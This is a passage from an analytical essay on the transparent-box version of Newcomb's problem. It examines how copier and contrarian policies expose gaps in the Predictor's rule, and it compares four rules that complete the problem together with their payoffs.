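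The slip is easier to see in the objector's later version of the charge. They said a problem is not decision-determined if the result depends on the agent's algorithm and not just its decision, and that one such case is enough. Nesov doubted that anyone could establish such a claim so easily. In his view, one thing depends on another if assuming something about the second lets you infer something about the first. Showing that a result does not depend on some further thing is much harder, because you may not have noticed the connection yet.

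The copier isn't the kind of exception the objector described, though they were right that a single exception refutes a universal claim. Suppose two copiers have the same algorithm and even think the same thoughts in front of the boxes. A Predictor who follows the unconditional rule may fill the box for one and not for the other, and it will be right both times, so their algorithms can't explain why one of them is rich. In Yudkowsky's example, by contrast, the superintelligence that insists on alphabetical order does respond to how an agent reasons. The usual description of the copiers leaves out whatever determines whether the box is filled.

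Under the unconditional rule, as long as the Predictor is right, everyone who one-boxes, including copiers, leaves with $1,000,000, and everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000. So if "decision" means the act that someone performs in front of the boxes, people who make the same decision get the same amount, and copiers are no problem for the definition. The objection works only if "decision" means the policy, because the same policy can lead to either sum.

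Nesov also said that the Predictor cannot make a correct forecast if the agent is "playing diagonal", which he took the objector to be describing. An agent who plays diagonal does the opposite of whatever the Predictor forecasts. The term comes from a type of mathematical proof that involves constructing something that disagrees with every item on a list. The objector pointed out that they had described the copying policy, not this contrarian one, and that in their example the Predictor wins in every situation.

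Nesov's claim is correct for contrarians under the unconditional rule, and Arbital uses the same agent to show that no Predictor could follow that rule for every agent. Nesov did not think this stopped the problem from being decision-determined, since the Predictor is wrong whatever it decides. But that doesn't settle whether the contrarian leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing, so Nesov's reply is incomplete here too.

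### An empty box for anyone who looks first

Another participant denied that the Predictor has any choice to make about copiers. They argued that if you play tit for tat, the Predictor foresees that you will base your decision on what you see in the box, so it never fills the box and you get $1,000 every time. Your decision process still determines the result, even though part of it concerns a full box that you never see.

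The word "therefore" is unjustified, because under the unconditional rule the Predictor would be equally accurate whether it left the box empty for copiers or filled it. Drescher's Predictor, however, would be wrong to leave it empty. So two people defending the same problem against the same objection disagreed about whether the copier gets $1,000,000 or $1,000, which is strong evidence that the usual description doesn't settle the question.

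The reply describes a possible Predictor, one that fills the large box if and only if the agent would one-box whether it saw the box full or empty. We can call this the both-views rule. This Predictor treats people who look first much as Nozick's treats people who flip coins. Nozick had to add a stipulation about coin-flippers in a footnote, and anyone who wants copiers to find an empty box has to add a similar one.

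With that qualification, the participant's general point is sound. Reacting to the Predictor is still a policy, and a problem can pay people according to their policies even if some of those policies depend on what the Predictor has done.

### Whether one gap disqualifies the problem

The objector was unwilling to overlook even one bad case. They said that a problem that is "decision-determined-unless-you-play-tit-for-tat" doesn't count at all, and that the real world does not return "undefined" very often. The remark about the real world is true, but it reveals a flaw in the description, not in the situation. If a copier faced a real Predictor, the large box would be either full or empty, and there would be an explanation for us to find.

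A commenter elsewhere in the discussion took the milder and more convincing view that, if both boxes are transparent, the problem is underspecified for agents who act on what they see, unless someone adds a rule to cover them. This omission doesn't affect what the problem specifies about unconditional one-boxers and two-boxers.

One can make the idea of a missed case more precise by writing the problem as a computer program, as Drescher and others did in a separate exchange. The program sets up the boxes, calls on the agent's decision procedure S and works out the payoff. Drescher worried that several programs might fit the same description faithfully and yet lead to different advice. One answer he received was that, if two programs that fit a description ever give different outputs for the same inputs, the description is underspecified. By that standard, a loose statement of the transparent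 problem clearly is, since it could mean either of these:

- Fill the large box if and only if S(full) = one-box.
- Fill the large box if and only if S(empty) = one-box.

The two programs give the same result for an agent that always one-boxes, and also for one that always two-boxes. But a copier finds a full box under the first program and an empty one under the second. The unconditional rule would naturally be written as "fill the large box if and only if S(contents) = one-box". A computer can't run this line as it stands, because the line uses the contents it is supposed to compute. A programmer would have to add instructions for searching for contents that satisfy the condition, and for what to do if the search finds two answers or none.

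The commenter who proposed this standard added that every problem in game theory is underspecified by it, because each one includes an opponent about whom you know little. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't specify what the other player will do, but few people conclude that its players have no decision to make. A player can estimate how likely the other is to cooperate. Similarly, someone who is unsure how the Predictor treats copiers can put a probability on it and use that as p.

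This gap often doesn't need to be filled. Suppose the Predictor never makes a mistake that it could have avoided. A constant one-boxer is then certain of $1,000,000. The copying policy is worth $1,000 + p × $999,000, where p is the probability that the copier finds the box full. This is never more than $1,000,000, so copying can't be the better policy however the gap is filled. The missing case would matter more if the Predictor sometimes erred, because a constant one-boxer who found the box empty would get nothing, while a copier would still get $1,000.

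Letting the Predictor make mistakes doesn't by itself determine how often copiers find the million. Arbital stipulates that the Predictor might be wrong next time, so that someone who sees a full box and considers taking both isn't considering something impossible. But under the unconditional rule, every forecast about a copier comes true, even one made at random. The Predictor's accuracy about copiers is therefore always 100%, however often they find the million.

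Contrarians pose a worse problem than the copiers the objector chose. The unconditional rule is contradictory for contrarians, not just incomplete, so there is no probability to estimate. Meacham's ban on policies that falsify the forecast would exclude contrarians but not copiers, who never falsify a forecast. The objector was right that copiers need separate treatment.

The copier shows that the unconditional rule doesn't fix an outcome for every policy, even if the Predictor knows the agent perfectly and never errs. So the problem needs another rule, or an addition to this one, before anyone can work out what each policy pays. But the copier doesn't show that every such rule must reward something other than the agent's decision. Drescher's rule is a counterexample if we count the policy as the decision.

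The objector's last step, that the problem may not be Newcomb-like, is even weaker. Yudkowsky uses "Newcomblike" for variants of Newcomb's problem, and a version that differs only in having a see-through box is surely one. Neal's stricter conditions do exclude it, but they would do so even if the rules fully covered agents that copy the predictor, because the participant would still know the prediction.

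## When a prediction shown to the agent can be correct

Under the unconditional rule, anyone who looks into the large box sees a prediction of what they will do. Copiers make either prediction come true, while contrarians make either one false. Both results follow from one equation, which applies whenever people learn of a prediction about themselves.

### Policies as functions

Write 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. Let P be the forecast that the agent sees, so that a full box is P = 1 and an empty box is P = 2, and let f(P) be what the agent does on seeing it. Then f is simply the agent's policy, and the forecast is correct exactly when

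f(P) = P.

A value of P that satisfies this equation is a **fixed point** of f, a prediction that comes true when the agent sees it.

| Policy | f(1) | f(2) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant one-boxer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant two-boxer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copying policy | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Contrarian policy | 2 | 1 | none |

A Predictor that follows the unconditional rule has to find a fixed point and fill the box accordingly, so the rule doesn't determine whether the box is full for copiers and can't be followed for contrarians.

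Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, arrive at the same equation for predictions in general. They think it will usually have no solution, and they treat the fatalist, an agent that always does what it hears predicted, as an exception. Counting the possible policies suggests otherwise. With n possible acts there are nⁿ functions from forecasts to acts, and (n − 1)ⁿ of them have no fixed point, because each forecast must then lead to one of the n − 1 other acts. The share without a fixed point is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25% for two acts, about 35% for ten, and never more than 37%. Even if we exclude policies that ignore the forecast, one of the two that remain with two acts has a fixed point. This count doesn't tell us how people behave, but it gives no reason to expect that a shown prediction will usually fail.

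### Why a better Predictor does no better

Rummens and Cuypers imagine a system that must predict which of two options, 0 or 1, another system will choose. The predictor must write down its answer by a set time. The other system sees the answer and chooses the opposite. Their universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time and the laws of nature fix its state at every later time, and the predictor has perfect information and unlimited computing power. It still fails, because a correct prediction P would have to satisfy P = not-P.

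The predictor can fail even when it knows what the other system will do. Suppose it writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then everybody, including the predictor, can work out that the other system will choose 1. But if the predictor wrote 1, the other system would choose 0. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that the predictor may have the right answer stored in its memory and be unable to reveal it without making it wrong.

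The same goes for a Predictor facing a contrarian. It may decide to leave the large box empty and know that the contrarian will then one-box. If it sealed this forecast in an envelope, it would be right every time, but it can't express the forecast by filling the box.

Extra speed would help the Predictor only if it could keep revising its forecast until the agent had no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers remark that this would hardly count as prediction. In any case, the Predictor in Newcomb's problem finishes filling the boxes before the agent chooses.

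The contrarian doesn't need any special kind of free will either. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you feed it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Any machine that can compute a function with two values can do this. A mechanical contrarian for Newcomb's problem would need little more than a camera and an arm.

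### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of predictability, and much of their discussion concerns a harder case, in which nobody shows the agent the prediction. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who wants above all to falsify whatever a predictor expects. This person has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that the person will choose a particular option, the person will work this out and choose something else. So the information either implies something false or implies nothing about the choice. Scriven concluded that if determinism means that everything is predictable in principle, then determinism is false.

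Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the proof has a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. For any given avoider there may be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that there could be a pair who both finish. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is safe, and if the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. If Scriven instead lets the avoider take as long as it likes, the predictor could do the same, and each would have to calculate forever unless both can finish after all.

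This is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't help a Predictor whose boxes are transparent. Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider who hears the prediction will falsify it, and a contrarian looking at a full box doesn't need to calculate the prediction, because the box reveals it. They also answer a common first reaction to the puzzle, that the predictor should work out its prediction and then reverse it. The avoider responds only to the final version, however many times the predictor reverses it.

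Rummens and Cuypers trace Scriven's mistake to a confusion between two kinds of predictor. Let U₀ be the initial state of the universe, P the prediction, and A the act. In a deterministic universe the laws fix both:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

An observer outside the universe makes a separate prediction, P\*, and can always set P\* = A. A predictor inside the universe needs P = A, but the laws already fix both P and A, so this condition may or may not hold. Scriven was therefore wrong to infer that the information doesn't imply what the person will do. It may imply this even though the predictor can't use it.

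In practice, a spectator who hides their prediction from the agent can predict as well as an observer outside the universe. Scriven notes that a person with n options can be sure of falsifying at most n − 1 predictors. With two options, a spectator who secretly bets against the Predictor whenever a contrarian is playing will win every time.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the opposite possibility in *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968). According to Rummens and Cuypers, he suggested that a deterministic universe could contain a complete and accurate book of someone's life, which that person reads without making any of it false. They agree that this is possible, but only if every prediction in the book is a fixed point for its reader, and they think such a book would be a freak occurrence. A constant one-boxer could read the page about the boxes without making it false.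 So could a copier, whether the page predicted one-boxing or two-boxing.

Ismael makes a similar observation about a machine that displays answers to questions. If we ask it what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct, so its information doesn't constrain its reply. The same is true of a Predictor facing a copier.

Ismael also argues that determinism doesn't imply that anything inside the universe could foresee everything. The laws fix the future only given the total state of the universe. In special relativity, some events that will have affected us by tomorrow are too far away to have affected us today, so nobody here could know about them. But the paradox doesn't depend on missing information, because Rummens and Cuypers give their predictor all the information it could need and it still fails. And the Predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to understand only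 one agent.

Philosophers still disagree over what the paradox reveals about determinism and free will. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) contends that it has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. The dispute about transparent boxes requires only the narrower claim that determinism doesn't guarantee that a correct prediction will stay correct when its subject sees it. All these views are consistent with that claim.

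### The likeness to the halting problem

Contrarians remind many people of the halting problem, the problem of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. Alan Turing proved that there is no such program. *The diagonalization method in quantum recursion theory* sets out the argument. Suppose there were one, called HALT. We could then write a program A that takes any program B and uses HALT to check whether B stops when it runs on its own code. A runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. So when A runs on its own code, it runs forever if HALT's answer is that A stops, and it stops if HALT's answer is that A runs forever. Either way HALT is wrong about A, so HALT can't exist.

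A does the opposite of what HALT predicts, as the contrarian does with the Predictor's forecast, and this is why Nesov spoke of "playing diagonal" in the LessWrong exchange. But A has to contain HALT, so every proposed halting program needs its own counterexample, which some other program could still judge correctly. The contrarian contains no copy of the Predictor, and the same contrarian defeats every Predictor whose forecast it sees. The Predictor can also stop the contrarian by closing the lid to hide the forecast, whereas withholding HALT's answer wouldn't stop A, which runs its own copy of HALT.

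Scriven's person, who works out the prediction without seeing it, is a closer match. Scriven compares this case to Gödel's theorem, which shows that each system of a certain kind has some formula it can't prove, but doesn't identify a formula that no system can prove. Scriven thinks that, similarly, each increase in what we know about a person makes some new predictions possible and others impossible. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider whom it can't predict. But they deny that Scriven has shown that there could be one avoider whom no predictor can predict. This stronger claim is true when the avoider sees the prediction, and it then needs no elaborate proof.

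The contrarian's behaviour is also easy to compute, since a table with two entries describes it completely. Victor Gijsbers constructed a version of the paradox that depends on undecidability, meaning that no procedure could settle the relevant question, and claims that undecidability underlies every version. Rummens replies that the example is technically correct, but that everything is decidable in some clear cases of the paradox. The transparent boxes support Rummens, because anyone can work out f(1) and f(2) for a contrarian and see that neither 1 nor 2 is a fixed point.

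### Filling the box by chance

The Predictor might try to escape by using chance. Suppose that it fills the large box with a probability q that equals the agent's overall probability of one-boxing. This is the gentler rule that Neal credits to Aaronson, applied to transparent boxes. If the agent one-boxes with probability a on seeing a full box and with probability b on seeing an empty one, q has to satisfy

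q = qa + (1 − q)b.

For a constant one-boxer q is 1, and for a constant two-boxer it is 0. For a contrarian, a is 0 and b is 1, so the equation becomes q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/2. For a copier it becomes q = q, which any probability satisfies. Every policy except the copier's, including those that involve flipping coins, has exactly one solution, q = b/(1 − a + b).

Chance therefore gives the contrarian a full box half the time, and it leaves with $1,001,000. Otherwise it finds an empty box and leaves with nothing. Its average payoff is $500,500, about half of what a constant one-boxer gets.

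However, every single forecast about the contrarian is still wrong. The box is full in half the trials and the contrarian one-boxes in half the trials, but never in the same ones. An agent who ignores the box and flips a fair coin also has q = 1/2, and the Predictor is right about that agent half the time. In general, the chance of a correct forecast is

qa + (1 − q)(1 − b),

which is 0 for contrarians and 1 for copiers, whatever q is. Random filling therefore removes the contradiction only by giving up on predicting what the contrarian does. It doesn't close the gap for copiers at all, since their q could be anything.

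It also works only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the odds. Suppose the Predictor writes q on the side of the box, and an agent one-boxes if this number is below 1/2 and otherwise two-boxes. If q is below 1/2, the agent is certain to one-box, so q should have been 1. Otherwise the agent is certain to two-box and q should have been 0, so no value of q is correct.

Scriven thought that people could falsify predictions about probabilities as easily as predictions about single acts. If the predictor expects someone to choose a certain way r% of the time, the person can choose that way (100 − r)% of the time. But this method fails when r is 50, because the two percentages are the same. To be sure of falsifying the prediction, the person needs a response that changes discontinuously as the prediction varies, like that of the agent who reads the number on the box.

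The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast of a vote and be right, even though the forecast influences voters. If the actual vote varies smoothly with the published forecast, the two must agree at some forecast. In discussing Simon, Scriven gives an example in which the vote jumps instead. Suppose that 52% of voters favour a candidate, but supporters making up 5% of the electorate will desert if the poll shows the candidate winning. A forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 47%, and any other forecast produces a vote of 52%, so the pollster can't publish a correct forecast.

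### Excluding the contrarian

Someone who wants to keep the unconditional rule can restrict who plays. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, does this in a footnote to a version of the transparent problem. He excludes contrarians, which is milder than claiming that nobody can be one. Copiers can still play, and Meacham assumes that the predictor is "stingy" and leaves the large box empty for them.

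The restriction doesn't weaken Meacham's argument about whether followers of EDT are open to the taunt about not being rich. The argument compares agents who take both boxes whatever they see with agents who take one box whatever they see. All of them have constant policies, so it doesn't matter who else may play.

The restriction works less well as a reply to someone who says the problem is badly posed, because it would be hard to maintain that real agents can't follow the contrarian policy. In Scriven's demonstration, a predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. One success proves little, because an all-knowing predictor might have announced the opposite, and Scriven might have been unable to defy that announcement. But if the guesses are random, the chance that ten in a row all differ from what the all-knowing predictor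 would have announced is 1 in 1,024.

So contrarians have to be excluded, which requires knowing what each agent would do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. A Predictor with this knowledge can use it to decide whether to fill the box, so it doesn't need to exclude anyone.

Meacham uses the same device in a betting problem from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, where deciding whom to exclude is even harder. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before you bet on a game, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win your bet. Meacham excludes people who would bet on the Red Sox if told they would win the bet and on the Yankees if told they would lose it, because the predictor couldn't consistently tell them either thing.

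This is true only of games that the Yankees win. If the Red Sox win, either announcement comes true. Someone who hears "win" backs the Red Sox and wins, and someone who hears "lose" backs the Yankees and loses. So the same bettor is in the contrarian's position in some games and the copier's in others, and the doorkeeper would have to know the results in advance to tell which.

MacDermott and colleagues instead change what the Predictor forecasts, so that no agent has to be excluded. Every policy has a value f(1), which is what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the policy has no fixed point. A Predictor can base its decision on this value, on f(2), or on both. This seems to me the better response because it leaves the agent free to choose any of the four policies.

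### Why the Predictor may be wrong

Many statements of the transparent problem allow the Predictor a small chance of error. Arbital suggests that it might be right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. A 1% error rate doesn't account for contrarians, because a Predictor that follows the unconditional rule is wrong about them 100% of the time.

The allowance is there for another reason, which is to keep EDT's expected payoffs defined. Suppose that you see a full box and wonder whether to take both. To follow EDT, you need the expected payoff given that you see a full box and take both. You calculate it from conditional probabilities, which have the probability of this event as their denominator. If the Predictor is infallible, that probability is zero under either the unconditional rule or the full-box rule, so the conditional probabilities are undefined.

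A small error rate solves this problem. Suppose a Predictor using the full-box rule misjudges 1% of agents of each kind, and before looking you think you are equally likely to be someone who would one-box or two-box on seeing a full box. The probability that you will see a full box and one-box is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the probability that you will see one and two-box is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Once you see that the box is full, you should be 99% confident that you will one-box. Two-boxing is now unlikely but still possible, and its expected payoff is $1,001,000. That payoff would be the same at any error rate above zero, even one in a billion.

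In Arbital's version, the Predictor's record comes only from games where the box was full, and everyone who saw a full box one-boxed. An EDT agent who imagines being the first to take both boxes can conclude that the Predictor has made its first mistake, not that the money is an illusion.

The agent must also be uncertain about its own choice. If it is certain that it would one-box on seeing a full box, two-boxing in that case has zero probability no matter how often the Predictor errs, and the payoff is again undefined.

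## Four rules that make the problem complete, and what each pays

A Predictor that knows how an agent would respond to a full box and to an empty one still needs a rule for deciding whether to put the million in the box. There are four policies, and a rule must assign either a full or an empty box to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Some of these have little to do with Newcomb's problem, such as filling the box only for agents who two-box in both cases.

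An agent that makes the same choice whatever it sees would choose the same way if the box were closed. If the transparent problem is to agree with the original about such agents, constant one-boxers must find a full box and constant two-boxers an empty one. That settles two of the four entries, and the other two, for the copier and the contrarian, can each be filled in two ways, so four rules remain.

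| Rule | The box is full if and only if the agent would one-box... | Copier finds | Contrarian finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-box | on seeing it full | a full box | an empty box |
| Empty-box | on seeing it empty | an empty box | a full box |
| Both-views | whichever content it saw | an empty box | an empty box |
| Either-view | on seeing at least one of the two contents | a full box | a full box |

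Each of the four rules completes the unconditional rule, because each agrees with it as far as the Predictor can follow it. Leaving errors aside, constant one-boxers find a full box and one-box, constant two-boxers find an empty box and two-box, and copiers make the choice that matches the box they find. Only contrarians end up with a box that doesn't match their choice, and that would happen whatever the Predictor did.

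The rules also don't penalise an agent for becoming more willing to one-box. If an agent changes one of its responses from two-boxing to one-boxing, the box either stays as it was or goes from empty to full. This follows from the two settled entries alone.

### Which rule people use

The full-box rule is the most common. Arbital and Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* both use it. MacDermott and colleagues first write that the Predictor must expect you to one-box "upon seeing it", where "it" could be the million or just the box. They later clarify that they mean seeing the box full.

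The both-views rule is also used, sometimes with smaller stakes. In one version, the large box holds $10,000 if and only if the Predictor expects that you would leave the small box whatever you saw in the large one. Meacham's stingy predictor, which leaves the box empty for copiers, fits this rule and the empty-box rule equally well, because the two rules differ only over contrarians, whom Meacham excludes.

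Other writers state only the unconditional rule, which MacDermott and colleagues find in papers by the philosophers David Gauthier (1989) and Frank Arntzenius (2008). Readers have to fill in for themselves what a copier would earn in such a version.

### The payoffs

Suppose the filling goes wrong in 1% of games, so that the agent finds the opposite of what the rule prescribes. Under the full-box rule, the box should be full for constant one-boxers and copiers, and empty for constant two-boxers and contrarians. Their average payoffs are:

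- Constant one-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Constant two-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
- Copier: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Contrarian: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010

The same arithmetic gives the other three rows.

| Rule | Constant one-boxer | Constant two-boxer | Copier | Contrarian | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
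| Full-box | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $10,010 | Copier |
| Empty-box | $990,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 | $990,990 | Contrarian |
| Both-views | $990,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 | $10,010 | Constant one-boxer |
| Either-view | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $990,990 | Contrarian |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate two of the figures in the full-box row. They give $11,000 for an agent that always takes both boxes, and $990,010 for one that has bound itself to one-box if it sees the million but may take the thousand if the million isn't there, which is the copying policy. (Their footnote for the first figure has $1,000,000 where it needs $1,001,000, so the printed sum comes to $10,990, but the $11,000 in their text is right.) They also describe an experiment that would measure such figures by randomly assigning policies to agents and recording what each agent receives. The assignment would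 have to come before the Predictor makes its prediction, since otherwise the prediction would be based on the agents' earlier policies.

An agent's responses help determine whether the Predictor fills the box, and they determine whether the agent takes the extra thousand. Under the full-box rule, the Predictor ignores what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, so the agent can safely take the thousand in that case. The copier takes it, and so earns $1,000 more than the constant one-boxer in one game out of a hundred, or $10 more per game on average.

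The empty-box rule does not depend on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The contrarian therefore earns the million by being willing to take only an empty box and leave with nothing, and it takes the thousand as well when the box turns out to be full. It beats the constant one-boxer by $990 and is the most profitable strategy under this rule, although it looked perverse under the unconditional rule.

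Under the both-views rule, an agent that takes the thousand in either case forfeits the million. The either-view rule requires one-boxing in only one of the two cases, so an agent earns more by one-boxing only in the case that seldom comes up. A copier gives up the thousand in 99% of games and a contrarian in 1%, so the contrarian earns $980 more per game on average.

So the best policy in "the" transparent problem depends on the rule. The error rate matters much less. Under each rule, the same policies are best at any error rate above zero and below 49.95%. With no errors, the only change is that the copier and the constant one-boxer tie at $1,000,000 under the full-box rule.

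The constant one-boxer never gets more than $990 less than the best policy, while the copier and the contrarian can each get about $979,000 less, or worse. So for an agent that doesn't know the rule, copying has a higher average payoff than constant one-boxing only if the agent is about 99.999% confident that the Predictor fills the box for copiers. The contrarian policy requires about 99.9% confidence that the Predictor fills the box for contrarians.

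Two rows of the table depend on where the errors come from. The calculation assumes that the Predictor reads the agent correctly and something then goes wrong with the filling. If the Predictor instead misjudges each of the agent's two responses 1% of the time, independently, the full-box and empty-box rows stay the same, because those rules depend on only one response. Under the both-views rule, a constant one-boxer now misses the million if the Predictor misjudges either response. Its average falls to $980,100, though it still has the best policy. Under the either-view rule, a constant one-boxer misses the million only if the Predictor misjudges both responses, which happens once in 10,000 games, so its average rises to $999,900. The contrarian has only one response that earns it the million, and averages about $991,090. The constant one-boxer therefore has the best policy under the either-view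 rule too, as long as the error rate per response is between roughly 0.1% and 49.9%.

### Why the prediction should depend on the policy

All four rules take the agent's policy as input, so they satisfy MacDermott and colleagues' principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the decision rule, not the decision.

Breaking the principle does no harm in the original problem. One can draw an arrow from the choice to the prediction, meaning only that the two are statistically related, and calculate with it, because the closed lid prevents the choice from depending on the prediction. When the lid is open, the choice can depend on the prediction, so the same arrow completes a cycle.

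A cycle is a problem because these models calculate probabilities in order, starting with variables that depend on nothing else in the graph, then moving to the variables that depend on those, and multiplying as they go. A cycle has no starting point, since the probability of a full box requires the probability that the agent one-boxes, and vice versa. Even if we specify both dependences anyway, no set of probabilities fits them for a contrarian. Suppose the box is full in 99% of the games in which the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the games in which it two-boxes. A contrarian never one-boxes in front of a full box, so the first condition can hold only if it never one-boxes at all. It must then always two-box. But a contrarian two-boxes only when the box is full, which contradicts the second condition.

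Taken literally, the same statistics also rule out copiers, though MacDermott and colleagues mention only the contrarian. A copier finds a full box in every game in which it one-boxes, not 99% of them. Copiers fit the statistics only if "99%" means "at least 99%", and they could then find full boxes at any frequency, from never to always.

To avoid the cycle, MacDermott and colleagues add a *mechanism* for each variable in the graph, which determines how the variable responds to whatever it depends on. The mechanism of the choice is the agent's policy. The mechanism of the prediction is how the Predictor decides whether to fill the box. The policy influences the Predictor's mechanism, which produces the contents of the box, and the contents and the policy together produce the choice. No arrow leads back to an earlier step, so each step can be worked out in order, starting with the policy.

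This fits the order of events in the story. The Predictor finishes before the agent chooses. At that time the choice doesn't exist yet, but the agent's way of responding to things does, or at least the facts that will shape it do. MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether the prediction depends on the policy causally, logically or only evidentially, so people who disagree about decision theory can all accept the principle.

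The principle guarantees a consistent story but allows all 16 rules, including the one that rewards only constant two-boxers. Only four remain if we also require that constant agents get what they would get with a closed box.

### How a Predictor could carry out the rules

So far we have assumed that the Predictor knows how the agent would respond. In *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Dawn Drescher (not Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*) considers how the Predictor might find out by simulating the agent, and how the result depends on the number of simulations.

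With one simulation, the Predictor shows the simulated agent either a full box or an empty one and fills the real box if the simulated agent one-boxes. This produces the full-box rule or the empty-box rule, depending on what the simulated agent sees. This method takes the least computation, but it can't distinguish all the policies. For example, an agent that one-boxes in front of a simulated full box might be a constant one-boxer or a copier.

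The Predictor can identify all four policies by simulating the agent twice, once seeing a full box and once seeing an empty one. It then needs a default for agents whose choice depends on what they see. Leaving the box empty for these agents gives the both-views rule, and filling it gives the either-view rule. Dawn Drescher finds the empty default more natural. If the Predictor instead tosses a fair coin for each such agent, copiers and contrarians both average $500,500, and constant one-boxing is best by a wide margin.

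In the intermediate scheme, "1.5 simulations", the Predictor first simulates the agent facing either a full or an empty box. If the simulated agent one-boxes with a full box or two-boxes with an empty one, its choice matches the content, and the Predictor stops and sets up the real box the same way. Otherwise, the Predictor simulates the agent facing the other content and applies the same test. If the choice doesn't match that content either, the Predictor uses the default.

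Copiers always pass on the first attempt, and contrarians never pass. Constant one-boxers pass on the first attempt if the first simulated box is full and on the second if it is empty. The reverse holds for constant two-boxers. If all four policies are equally common, the Predictor runs an average of 1.5 simulations per agent.

This procedure searches for a fixed point. It is the unconditional rule with two missing instructions added, which are to take the first answer found if there are two and to use the default if there are none. The two possible search orders and two possible defaults combine to produce exactly the four rules.

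| First simulated box | Default is a full box | Default is an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Either-view rule | Full-box rule |
| Empty | Empty-box rule | Both-views rule |

The order of the simulations determines what copiers find in the box, and the default determines it for contrarians. In two of the four combinations of order and default, the second simulation makes no difference. If the Predictor tests a full box first and the default is an empty box, every agent that fails the first test ends up with an empty box, whatever the second test shows. The same holds with full and empty swapped.

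Dawn Drescher also suggests a default outside these four rules, which is to leave both boxes empty. The Predictor could do this for both copiers and contrarians, or only for contrarians while choosing at random for copiers. Compared with the ordinary empty default, a copier would lose $1,000. A contrarian would lose nothing, because it already leaves the $1,000 behind when the large box is empty. This default is attractive because two empty boxes show that the Predictor has in effect made no forecast, so the contrarian has nothing to falsify.

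Simulation produces these rules only if the simulated agent can't tell that it is in a simulation. Otherwise an agent could one-box in simulations and two-box in front of the real boxes, and the Predictor would learn nothing about how it behaves when the money is real. Dawn Drescher points out that an agent can't carry out this plan, because a full box looks the same to it in the simulation and in reality. The exception is the default with two empty boxes. If the Predictor never simulates that arrangement, an agent that sees it knows that the boxes are real, but it can't win anything from them.

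Agents that choose partly at random need more than two simulations. Dawn Drescher imagines simulating each case many times to estimate how often the agent one-boxes, and notes that the randomness would have to be genuine, since a simulation could reproduce a pseudo-random sequence. The Predictor would also need a further rule for agents that one-box most of the time. MacDermott and colleagues consider only agents that don't randomise, and suggest treating a coin-flipper as an agent that observes a coin before it chooses. Such an agent may see a full or empty box with either heads or tails, so it has 16 possible policies, and the four rules as they stand no longer cover every case.

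With a single simulation of a full box, the rule at least extends naturally to agents that randomize. An agent that one-boxes 70% of the time on seeing the million gets a full box 70% of the time. Randomizing is then a poor idea, because each percentage point by which the agent lowers its chance of one-boxing costs it about $10,000 in expected winnings from the large box and gains it at most about $10 from the small one.

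### Whether this still counts as predicting the choice

A critic could accept all of this and reply that the full-box rule changes what the Predictor forecasts. Newcomb's Predictor forecasts what you will do, but under the full-box rule it forecasts what you would do if you saw a full box, which may never happen. If it leaves the box empty, it has made no forecast about the choice you now face, so you can take one box or both without proving it wrong.

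In the original problem, predicting what you will do is the same as predicting how you would respond to seeing a closed box, because everyone sees a closed box. Nozick's Predictor could have been predicting responses to an observation all along without anyone having a reason to notice. When the box is transparent, you might see it full or empty, so how you would respond to a given observation has to be distinguished from what you will actually do.

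The Predictor also does not become worse at forecasting acts. If it reads every agent correctly, the contents of the box match what the agent goes on to do under any of the four rules, except when the agent is a contrarian. The critic is right that the contents are no longer a forecast of everyone's act, but no Predictor could make them match a contrarian's act.

The objection is harder to answer for agents that never see the box they are being judged on. If the Predictor is infallible and follows the full-box rule, a constant two-boxer can never face a full box, so it is unclear what makes a prediction of its behaviour there correct. In the discussion of *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, a reader answered that the Predictor can still simulate a two-boxer, show it a simulated full box and see what happens, and that this is easy to formalise with computer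 programs for the two parties. This fully answers the objection for programs, because a program has an output for the input "full" even if it never receives that input outside a simulation. For people, the answer assumes that there is some fact about how they would respond, but we make that assumption whenever we say that someone would have accepted a job if the firm had offered it.

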